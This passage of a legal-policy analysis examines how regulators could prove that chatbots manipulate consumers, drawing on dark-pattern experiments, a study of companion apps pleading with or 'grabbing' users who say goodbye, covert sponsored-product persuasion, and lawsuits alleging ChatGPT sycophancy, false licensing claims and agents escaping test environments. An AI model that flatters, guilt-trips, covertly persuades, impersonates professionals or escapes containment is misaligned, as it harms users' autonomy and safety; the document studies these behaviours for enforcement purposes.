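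EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) notes that Amazon had been warned: EPIC, a US privacy group, and its European partners criticized the design of Prime more than four years before the settlement. Amazon's response in Europe also became evidence that it knew how to make cancellation clearer. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabeled a misleading button in the cancellation process "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but American customers did not get the new label until October 2022.

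The same could happen with companion chatbots. Once Washington State's rules for minors take effect in January 2027, a company may stop its chatbot from guilt-tripping teenagers in Seattle. If an adult in Oregon then complains about guilt-tripping, the company will find it hard to claim that it can't control the behavior. It could still argue that adults want a more emotional companion, but that argument justifies warmth better than it justifies guilt-tripping.

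A warning has to be specific to be useful as evidence. A company learns little from a review that calls its app "creepy," but if an agency sends it a letter documenting 48 recorded pleas from 400 test conversations, it learns exactly what is wrong and how often the testers saw it, and it cannot claim ignorance after that date. As soon as its undercover test is finished, an agency that wants a quick change as well as a strong case could order the company to preserve the current model and prompts, and then send such a letter.

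The company should then get a reasonable time to act. Retraining a model can take weeks, and a hurried fix may cause new problems. But OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its April update in one night by changing the system prompt. If a company's chatbot still pleads with users six months after a detailed warning, the company would need to show that it tried a similar fix and that it didn't work.

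## Proving that the conduct affects consumers' decisions

A company can know that its chatbot pleads with users who try to leave and still argue that the pleas make no difference. Unless the conduct is on a blacklist or breaches a fixed duty, the agency then has to show a likely effect on people's choices or an injury. To do so, it needs to know what users would have done if the chatbot hadn't pleaded with them.

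### Experiments on websites

Companies often make this kind of comparison themselves, and the FTC used their own tests as evidence against Amazon and Credit Karma. If a company has no test, an agency can commission a survey with a control group. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that her contract does not allow cancellation. The agency shows one group of people that conversation, shows a control group the same conversation without the false sentence, and asks both whether she can cancel. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the control group say she cannot, the sentence misled about half of the people who read it. Without a control group, the agency would have also blamed the company for the 20% who would have believed this anyway.

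Such surveys measure what people believe. To test how people act, researchers build a realistic page and randomly assign people to different versions of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their choices almost certainly comes from the differences between the versions.

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the founding experiment of this kind. Luguri and Strahilevitz told 1,963 American adults they now had an identity theft protection plan, which would cost money after a free period, and varied how hard it was to decline. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% kept the plan. A mild version recommended accepting and made people click through a guilt-inducing refusal, and 25.8% kept it. An aggressive version added screens people had to wait through and a confusing final question, and 41.9% kept it.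 Participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody paid anything. The aggressive version also made people angry, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash.

A company could object that some of the extra subscribers wanted the plan once they had thought about it. A later experiment by Strahilevitz and others, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, addresses that objection. More than 1,700 people signed up for a fake video streaming service and made six choices about privacy. The researchers told half of them to always pick the most private option, so any other choice by that half was a mistake rather than a preference. Dark patterns such as nagging and extra clicks still led many of them to give up data. An agency could test a chatbot the same way, by telling participants to cancel a subscription and counting how many fail.

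The effect extends beyond the United States. In a survey of more than 35,000 people in 20 countries, the OECD (2024) found that dark patterns had affected nine in ten. That figure depends on what people noticed and remembered, but the OECD also ran online experiments across 20 countries that year. In these, 46.7% of participants accepted a video streaming subscription when the design was plain, and 87.9% did when it had a prominent "yes" button, obstacles to refusing and repeated requests. More than half of the people who accepted with the second design would probably have accepted anyway, so an agency would have to allow for them when estimating consumers' losses.

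### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports tests of almost exactly the conduct in the bedtime example. The researchers first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often tell when an engaged user is about to leave.

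#### What the apps replied

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time to keep earlier chats from influencing the reply. They collected 200 replies per app. Two researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed very closely.

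PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

These percentages depend on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A company could fairly call "You're leaving already?" good manners, but it would have more trouble defending a character that grabs the user's arm. The rates could also have been different with other characters, because on three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random.

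#### How long people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After the reply, they could end the conversation at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
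|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
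| Physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The study's often quoted 14-fold increase is in the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say. The increase is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no messages. The same hint added about 82 seconds to the conversation.

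The participants also rated their feelings just after the chatbot's reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, and participants in that group expressed it in every continued chat the researchers read. The other replies worked partly by provoking anger, which led people to write more but not to stay much longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the results. These explanations are less certain than the measured times, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions.

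Many people stayed just to be polite. Of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about 43% included a courteous reply, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. One participant assured the chatbot, after several pleas from it, that it had been "more than enough".

In another experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. It made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than the control group did.

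#### When the tactics backfired

A further 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and said how they would react. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. Those two replies also made people more willing to criticize the app to others and more likely to think that somebody should sue the company. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say had no significant effect on any of these reactions, although people recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

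The reply that worked best was therefore among the least likely to drive customers away or prompt complaints. People who read the hint in someone else's conversation found little to object to, but people who received it stayed six times as long as the control group. An agency that only surveys people about transcripts could miss the most effective tactics.

#### What an agency could do with the study

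The farewell study is good evidence that a few words when a user says goodbye can change how long people use a chatbot. EU guidance already treats continued use as a transactional decision, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would settle the question. An authority could call De Freitas as an expert and present the experiment alongside its own recordings of a real app using the same words.

The company's expert would raise several objections. The participants were paid to chat with a stranger and had to say goodbye when the researchers told them to, so most were not staying despite wanting to go to bed. Nobody bought, renewed or cancelled anything. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the manipulative ones invited an answer. A harmless question such as "Any plans for tomorrow?" might have kept people for half a minute too, and a control group that received one would have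 shown how much of the effect came from the manipulation.

The study is much weaker as proof of injury. A single extra minute is not a substantial loss, and the experiments don't show what happens over months. To prove unfairness in the United States, an agency would need to follow real users and compare their sleep, spending or cancellations.

### Chatbots that promote sponsored products

The effect is easier to measure in commercial settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a Kindle title to keep. Their software secretly designated a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They tested chatbots running on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found similar results across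 them.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

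The detection figures are average accuracy scores, which count people who noticed no bias as zero.

Switching from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself on consumers' choices, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did change them. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the company could not argue that the chatbot had simply recommended better ones, so this is about as clear as proof of a changed decision can be.

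Salvi and colleagues found little evidence that the chatbot's steering harmed people. They offered everyone a dollar in exchange for the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. People whom the chatbot had steered seemed to value their choice as much as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with one point in the search group. A few people evidently minded, but most did not. However, a free novel is unlikely to do much harm, since a reader may enjoy a book she would not have chosen. The result could be quite different for a loan or an expensive phone contract.

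The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was small enough to be due to chance, so a company whose defense relies on the word "Sponsored" should have to show that the label works in conversation.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tobias Werner and others in which participants who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option. A company therefore can't assume that a customer who noticed the steering chose freely.

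Their own trip-planning study found, conversely, that a warning can change people's decisions without making them notice more manipulation. It compared a control group with four versions of the warning tool, an animated dog that watched the conversation. When the dog barked at a suspicious reply and users could dismiss the warning, they followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Half of the control group picked a hotel that the chatbot had praised despite its lower rating and higher price, but only 13% of those who got the dismissible warning did. Yet the people who got this warning reported no greater awareness of manipulation than the control group and flagged hardly any more of it.

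The other versions did not produce a statistically reliable improvement. Two explained the tactics beforehand, and one made people write a response to each warning before they could continue. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The experiment measured the effect of the warnings, not of the dark patterns, so an agency should be careful about using it to prove that manipulation affects consumers' decisions. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the 71.7% figure does not show how many would have accepted the same suggestions from an honest one. The dog also barked at some harmless replies, and it may have made people warier of the chatbot in general. Measuring the effect of the manipulation would have required another group whose chatbot made the same recommendations without flattery or slanted descriptions.

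### The shoppers who spent 400% more

Outside experiments, chatbot users are often compared with the wrong group. In 2026 the American department store Macy's launched Ask Macy's, a shopping chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini. In *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, an article for the law firm Jones Walker, Loring (2026) reports that Ask Macy's users spent 400% more than other shoppers and treats this as evidence that chatbots are optimized for engagement.

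Loring cites Bloomberg, as does *Macy's just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant* (Munis, 2026), whose headline gives "nearly 400% more" and whose text gives about 4.75 times. The figure came from a Macy's spokesperson, who told Customer Experience Dive that during a trial period, revenue per visit was 4.75 times higher among customers who used the chatbot than among those who didn't. That is 375% more, which journalists rounded up. By June, Fortune (2026) reported almost five times the spending per session among people who used one feature, which suggests outfits based on a customer's photo. Those customers are a different group and probably even keener. eCommerceNews notes that Macy's released no broader financial figures with its claim.

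A shopper who needs a dress for a wedding on Saturday has more reason to ask the chatbot for help than someone who is just browsing, and she was already more likely to buy something before she used it. Max Magni, the Macy's executive in charge of the chatbot, suggested much the same to Bloomberg.

The ratio can be the same whether or not the chatbot affects spending. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors use its chatbot and spend $38 each, while the rest spend $8, so that users spend 4.75 times as much. If the chatbot has no effect, removing it would leave average spending at $9.50 per visitor. If it doubled users' spending from $19, removing it would lower the average to $8.55.

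To tell them apart, an investigator must compare everyone who was offered the chatbot, including the many who ignored it, with everyone who was not. In the second case the gap is 95 cents per visitor. Dividing that gap by the 5% who used the chatbot gives an effect of $19 per user. Macy's may have the data for this comparison, because it offered the chatbot to about half of its website's visitors before extending it to everyone, according to Google Cloud's *A New Era for Online Shopping* (2026). The comparison would be fair only if Macy's chose that half at random. Even a large effect would not show that Macy's had done anything wrong, because a chatbot can also increase sales by being helpful.

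#### The same problem in chat logs

An agency could make a similar mistake with chat logs. It might find that users who received a plea stayed forty minutes longer than others, and conclude that the plea kept them there. But if the chatbot pleads mostly with users who have been affectionate all evening, those users might have stayed anyway. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes the general problem. Each message depends on what the user has already written, so users who receive different messages already differed before receiving them. Comparing conversations with identical histories helps, but it cannot remove differences that don't appear in the text, such as whether a user has work in the morning.

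Purchases are harder still, because they often happen outside the conversation. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) describes a user who asks for an inexpensive hotel and rejects the chatbot's suggestion as too expensive. The log does not show whether she booked that hotel later. The paper counts a missing reaction as unknown, not as a failure to persuade, and an agency should do the same. It also cites a July 2026 survey in which about 57% of Americans who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and about as many said they had decided against a purchase because of one. These survey answers show that people take chatbots' advice seriously, which helps to prove that a false claim is material, but they cannot show what a particular company's chatbot did.

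### Averages and the people they hide

Suppose a chatbot's pleas have no effect on 98 of every 100 users but keep the other two up an extra 50 minutes every night. The average effect is one minute per user per night. The company could truthfully cite that average in court, and a judge might doubt that the case was worth bringing.

The farewell experiment shows a hint of this pattern. People whom the chatbot "grabbed" stayed for 63 seconds on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times varied, was 125 seconds, so many people must have left almost at once while a few stayed for several minutes. The ten-minute limit also kept the longest stays out of the data. An agency should therefore ask how many people stayed an extra hour, as well as how long the average stay was.

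Personalization makes averages even less informative. A chatbot may bring up a divorce with one user and football with another. An experiment that shows everyone the same sentence doesn't measure the effect of either conversation.

#### Looking at smaller groups

The usual remedy is subgroup analysis, which estimates the effect separately for people who share a trait. Research on websites offers only limited guidance on which traits to choose. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns, but the later streaming experiment found effects across ages, incomes and levels of education. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found only weak evidence that such traits make much difference. For a companion chatbot, it would make more sense to start with the information the software has about a user, such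 as a recent bereavement.

Estimates for small groups are imprecise. Suppose 2,000 people take part in an experiment, half receive a plea, and individual times have a standard deviation of 100 seconds. The agency can estimate the overall effect to within about 9 seconds either way. If 5% of the participants are recently bereaved, only about 50 bereaved people receive the plea and about 50 do not, so the margin for that group is 39 seconds. To get a more precise estimate for bereaved people, the agency would have to recruit them specifically.

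Testing many groups creates false discoveries, just as scoring many tactics does in an undercover test. If a plea has no effect on anyone and an agency checks twelve unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one "vulnerable" group. The number of tests grows quickly in studies of personalization. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment that followed users of personalized chatbots over time, reports models with 71 terms across 16 outcomes. Its researchers named their main outcomes in advance, including closeness and over-reliance, to guard against false discoveries. An agency should likewise list its groups in its dated plan, adjust the threshold for the number of tests and confirm any unexpected result with new participants.

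The analysis should also compare lonely users with other users directly. A significant effect only among lonely users does not prove that the two groups differ, because the result for other users may only reflect a smaller sample.

An agency could not ethically assign grieving people to a chatbot that begs them not to leave. But the company could turn off the pleas for a randomly chosen half of its existing users, then compare how long the two groups stay, how they sleep and whether they renew their subscriptions. No user would receive more pleas than before, and the experiment would include long-standing relationships with the chatbot, which a fifteen-minute chat with Jessie cannot reproduce.

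#### Simulated users

Testing the chatbot on simulated users instead of people would avoid the ethical problem and cost far less. A researcher could give a thousand of them different ages, incomes and recent losses, and have the chatbot plead with each one. But *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which itself tests a shopping chatbot on simulated customers, cautions that they are not reliable stand-ins for people in general. A language model playing a user can write "I really should go to bed", but it is never tired, and it may give in or refuse because of how its developers trained it.

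De Freitas and colleagues used a simulated user only to collect the apps' replies, and recruited people to measure how those replies affect users. An agency should divide the work in the same way. It could use simulated users to choose which of fifty replies to test on people, after checking that the simulation reproduces known results from people. The simulation fails that check if simulated users stay longest when a chatbot says it needs them and ignore one that hints it has more to say, because people did the opposite.

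## Lawsuits against chatbot companies and the defenses they meet

Governments that have sued chatbot companies have mostly compared the companies' public promises with conversations that ended badly. They have not based their cases on experiments like the farewell study. Courts have decided very little so far.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the state's consumer statute, along with negligence. OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and has promoted it for managing health care. Florida lists users whom the chatbot allegedly helped toward suicide, an overdose or murder.

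Florida claims firsthand knowledge only of what OpenAI and Altman have stated publicly. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it thinks the facts are true but has not confirmed them firsthand. Plaintiffs often start this way, because a lawsuit gives them the right to demand documents and testimony. But Florida's attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, and the factual allegations cite no internal document obtained through such a subpoena. They draw on news articles, other people's lawsuits, published studies and the public remarks of former employees, including Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

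The Florida Attorney General says prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT merely gave him factual information and is not responsible for the shooting.

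#### The evidence on flattery

Florida's main example of flattery is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a historic discovery in mathematics. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it was not. Florida alleges that the chatbot also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he bought one immediately. This is the complaint's most direct allegation linking flattery to a purchase. However, Brooks lived in Canada, and Florida took his story from a magazine.

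Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later scored Brooks's chat log with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures are the closest the complaint comes to measuring how often ChatGPT is sycophantic, but they come from a single conversation, which Brooks shared because it had gone so badly.

The other figures in the complaint measure something else. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Users had chosen to share those conversations, and "yes" is the right answer to many questions. Showing sycophancy would require checking how often the "yes" was wrong. Florida also cites psychiatrist Andrew Clark's finding that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month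 "90% of the time". Clark put the plan to ten chatbots, so the figure means that nine of them supported it, not that ChatGPT did so 90% of the time.

Florida cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds, for its description of a typical conversation, its most disturbing example and a remark by the group's chief executive that ChatGPT had no guardrails. It leaves out a more useful number from the same group, which sent 60 prompts to OpenAI's model 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That is a proper rate, but it measures dangerous content rather than manipulation and comes from the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

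#### An admission about a different version

The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida connects this admission to five users, including Brooks and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. But the admission was about an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. Raine died on 11 April, before the update, and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

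OpenAI's later tests suggest that GPT-4o was sycophantic both before and after that update. Florida would still need to know which model version each person talked to. An agency that applies a company's admission about one version to another gives the company an easy objection.

### Eight states on one day

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's, Kris Mayes, are Republicans.

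The attorneys general filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases, writes Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He uses Arizona's five counts as a guide to the rest:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store ratings.
- It hid its use of dark patterns, such as humanlike design and sycophancy, to make users dependent.
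- It unfairly offered a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing.
- It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its test environments and hid from consumers that its AI agents had escaped and hacked other systems.

#### The hidden dark patterns

Only Arizona's second count is mainly about manipulation. The idea had circulated among attorneys general for most of a year. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) announced. Their letter, posted by the Iowa Attorney General, classifies sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns. It quotes chatbots telling users "They are killing me, it hurts" and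 "Look at what you've built. It's real", as well as the assurance that Brooks received, which Florida used again six months later.

Arizona alleges an omission, so it must prove that ChatGPT has these tendencies, that OpenAI did not disclose them and that the information would have mattered to users. Arizona's consumer fraud statute also requires proof that the company intended people to rely on the omission, an intent the FTC does not have to prove.

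OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT's friendly manner is obvious and that it published two accounts of the sycophantic update in spring 2025. This defense works well for humanlike design, because users can notice the tone themselves, but less well for sycophancy, which participants in the trip-planning study rarely noticed. Few users read a company's blog, and both accounts described a version OpenAI had already withdrawn.

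#### Variations between the states

Montana has a more direct route for minors. Its privacy law forbids companies from using a design feature "to significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a product without consent, which for a child must come from a parent. Montana would not have to prove that anyone was deceived, but it would have to show that humanlike warmth or flattery had this purpose or this effect, depending on how courts read "to". This would be the first of these cases in which an A/B test or an experiment like the farewell study would be relevant evidence.

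Arkansas adds claims under its privacy law for children and teenagers, as well as claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Iowa stresses harm to older residents, which can raise the penalties.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack", and conceded that no system is perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, according to the Associated Press story *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (WDBO, 2026).

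A court can learn little from that average about the teenagers the states are worried about. If 95 of every 100 users spent ten minutes a day with the chatbot and the other five spent an hour and a half, the average would be 14 minutes. A judge may decide that the newer protections make some of the orders the states want unnecessary, but those protections do not settle whether OpenAI's earlier safety claims were true.

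No court has ruled on the allegations. The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the technology newsletter Platformer. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, the company knew they were not. A judge added $567 million in August. New Mexico had stronger evidence than the eight states have made public so far, because its investigators had opened decoy accounts posing as children and it had Meta's internal documents. Zweifel-Keegan describes the states' shared evidence against OpenAI, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, as limited "for now".

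### Character.AI

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a companion chatbot company, Character.AI. It alleges that the company "intentionally modeled" its chatbots to simulate friendship, empathy and trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The simulation is obvious to anyone who opens the app, since it is most of what the app offers. Kentucky will have a harder time showing that the company knew how that design affected children and kept it anyway.

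Pennsylvania took a narrower approach in May 2026. A state investigator told a Character.AI character, which presented itself as a psychiatrist, that she felt depressed. The state alleges that the character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave a false license number. Pennsylvania sued under its law on who may practice medicine, so it did not need to prove that the reply changed anyone's decision. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the action a landmark in policing AI products that pose as licensed professionals.

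Pennsylvania's case looks more like ordinary undercover work than any other American case. An official asked the chatbot a question and could check its answer against the state's register. One conversation is enough to prove that the chatbot made such a claim, but Pennsylvania would need many more to show that the product makes it regularly.

### Italy's missing warnings

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In 2025 it opened cases against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose Nova AI app gives users access to other firms' models. Both cases concern what the companies told users about their products. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, by the Belgrade law firm BDK Advokati, describes the evidence in the authority's opening notices.

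Officials could collect almost all of this evidence by looking at a screen. DeepSeek's chat window displayed the line "AI-generated, for reference only" in English, even to people writing in Italian. A fuller warning about errors appeared only in the terms of use, which were also in English and linked from the bottom of the homepage. The sign-up and login pages had no warning. Nova AI did not warn about hallucinations anywhere. It was also unclear which models free users would get, since Nova AI named only ChatGPT and Gemini in some places and added Claude and DeepSeek in others.

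The AGCM treats the choice to use one chatbot instead of a competitor's as a transactional decision, even if the user pays nothing, which helps agencies bring cases about free chatbots. It adds that a missing warning can distort later decisions about health, money or law, because people may rely on answers they would otherwise have checked.

The authority closed the DeepSeek case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after the company made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian, that answers may contain errors. Such warnings help a user who might trust an invented legal deadline, but not one whom the chatbot flatters, because they don't mention that its praise may be unearned.

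### What the cases have in common

The states and the AGCM have concentrated on advertisements, sign-up pages and missing warnings, which are much the same for every user of a chatbot. This lets them use the methods that agencies used on websites. For example, anyone can save a copy of a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and the state then has to prove only that the claim is misleading.

For that second step, the cases rely heavily on material that others disclosed, such as logs from grieving families, leaked documents and former employees' accounts. In August 2025, for example, 44 attorneys general warned twelve companies, based partly on Meta's leaked chatbot guidelines, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). None of the cases relies mainly on measurements of how often the product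 manipulates people in actual use.

A state can win without statistics on how a chatbot behaves. If a company promised that its chatbot would not encourage self-harm, a few authentic logs may be enough to show that the promise was false. A log in which the chatbot discusses methods of suicide is also far more likely to move a jury than a table showing how often it pleads with users.

But a victory on those grounds would address manipulation only indirectly. A company found to have exaggerated its product's safety can stop making the claim, add a warning and leave the chatbot as flattering as before. The cases therefore show that consumer law applies to chatbot companies, but not yet that an agency can prove in court that a chatbot manipulates people. Arizona's count on hidden dark patterns and Montana's on design features come closest to testing whether an agency can. Both states can now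 use the lawsuits to demand the logs and experiments they would need as evidence.

### Responsibility for a reply that nobody wrote

A company sued over its chatbot's words can point out that no employee wrote or approved them. Air Canada made a version of this argument in an early case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt flew at full price and applied within that period, but the airline refused because it did not give the discount after travel, a policy stated on a page linked in the chatbot's reply.

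Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot of the conversation.

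Lawyers around the world cite the Air Canada decision, but it is weaker support than its fame suggests. It binds no other court, and it concerned negligence in a private dispute. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot probably chose from prepared answers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not have to consider a reply generated by a model.

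Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, has since addressed that situation in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, which tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee. A shop is liable when a sales assistant invents a refund rule, even if the manager never told the assistant to, and it is now liable for its chatbot in the same way. The CMA advises businesses to train and test an agent before using it, have people check its work regularly, and correct problems quickly, especially if it deals with many customers or with vulnerable ones. One of its examples is an agent that keeps giving customers wrong information about their cancellation rights.

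The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out. A court could disagree with it, although British law already makes traders liable for misleading statements without proof of intent. The steps the CMA lists are probably more useful to an agency than the comparison with employees. A company that cannot produce its tests, conversation reviews or any record of a correction will struggle to argue that a bad reply was an unforeseeable accident.

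The comparison with an employee also fits companion chatbots less well. The CMA wrote mainly about chatbots that handle refunds, queries and marketing, where a reply is either right or wrong. An employer can tell staff the refund policy, but it is harder to specify how affectionate a companion chatbot should be when a user says goodnight. The company is still responsible for that reply, but the agency has to decide whether the reply broke any rule.

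American states can weaken their cases by alleging more than they need to prove. Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed sycophancy to manipulate users, while OpenAI's published account describes it as an unwanted result of several training changes. Florida doesn't need to prove intent to establish deception, because the test under its statute is whether a practice is likely to mislead. If its lawyers build the case around a deliberate plan and the documents show an accident, the case will be harder to win.

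#### A model from another supplier

Many chatbot companies rent their models, so each firm in the chain can blame another. The CMA rejects this defense as well. It holds a business responsible even if someone else designed or provides the agent, and says the business should raise consumer law with the supplier before buying. The Italian authority likewise pursued ScaleUp, although other companies built the models that Nova AI uses.

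This is sensible because the company that runs the app chooses the model, writes the system prompt, and is the only company the user deals with. The supplier may also be liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge allowed claims to proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component of Character.AI's product.

### The claim that the user provoked it

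Chatbots follow the user's lead, so companies often blame the user for where a conversation went. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company answered that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Florida alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in his discussions of suicide. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation. A court would have to read the whole log to decide how much weight to give the referrals.

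*Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that OpenAI will also argue that people who came to harm were in crisis long before they opened the app. This is a serious defense to a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but a much weaker one to a deception charge, because the state only has to show that the company's statement about safety was likely to mislead. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers will assume that this includes unhappy teenagers.

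The defense that the user prompted the chatbot's behavior matters more when the charge is manipulation itself. If a user has asked a character to act jealous, its jealousy is part of the service. An agency can best answer this defense with conversations in which the user did not ask for such behavior. These are rare in chat logs from tragedies, because by then the user and the chatbot have been shaping each other's messages for weeks.

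### The claim that a disclaimer was enough

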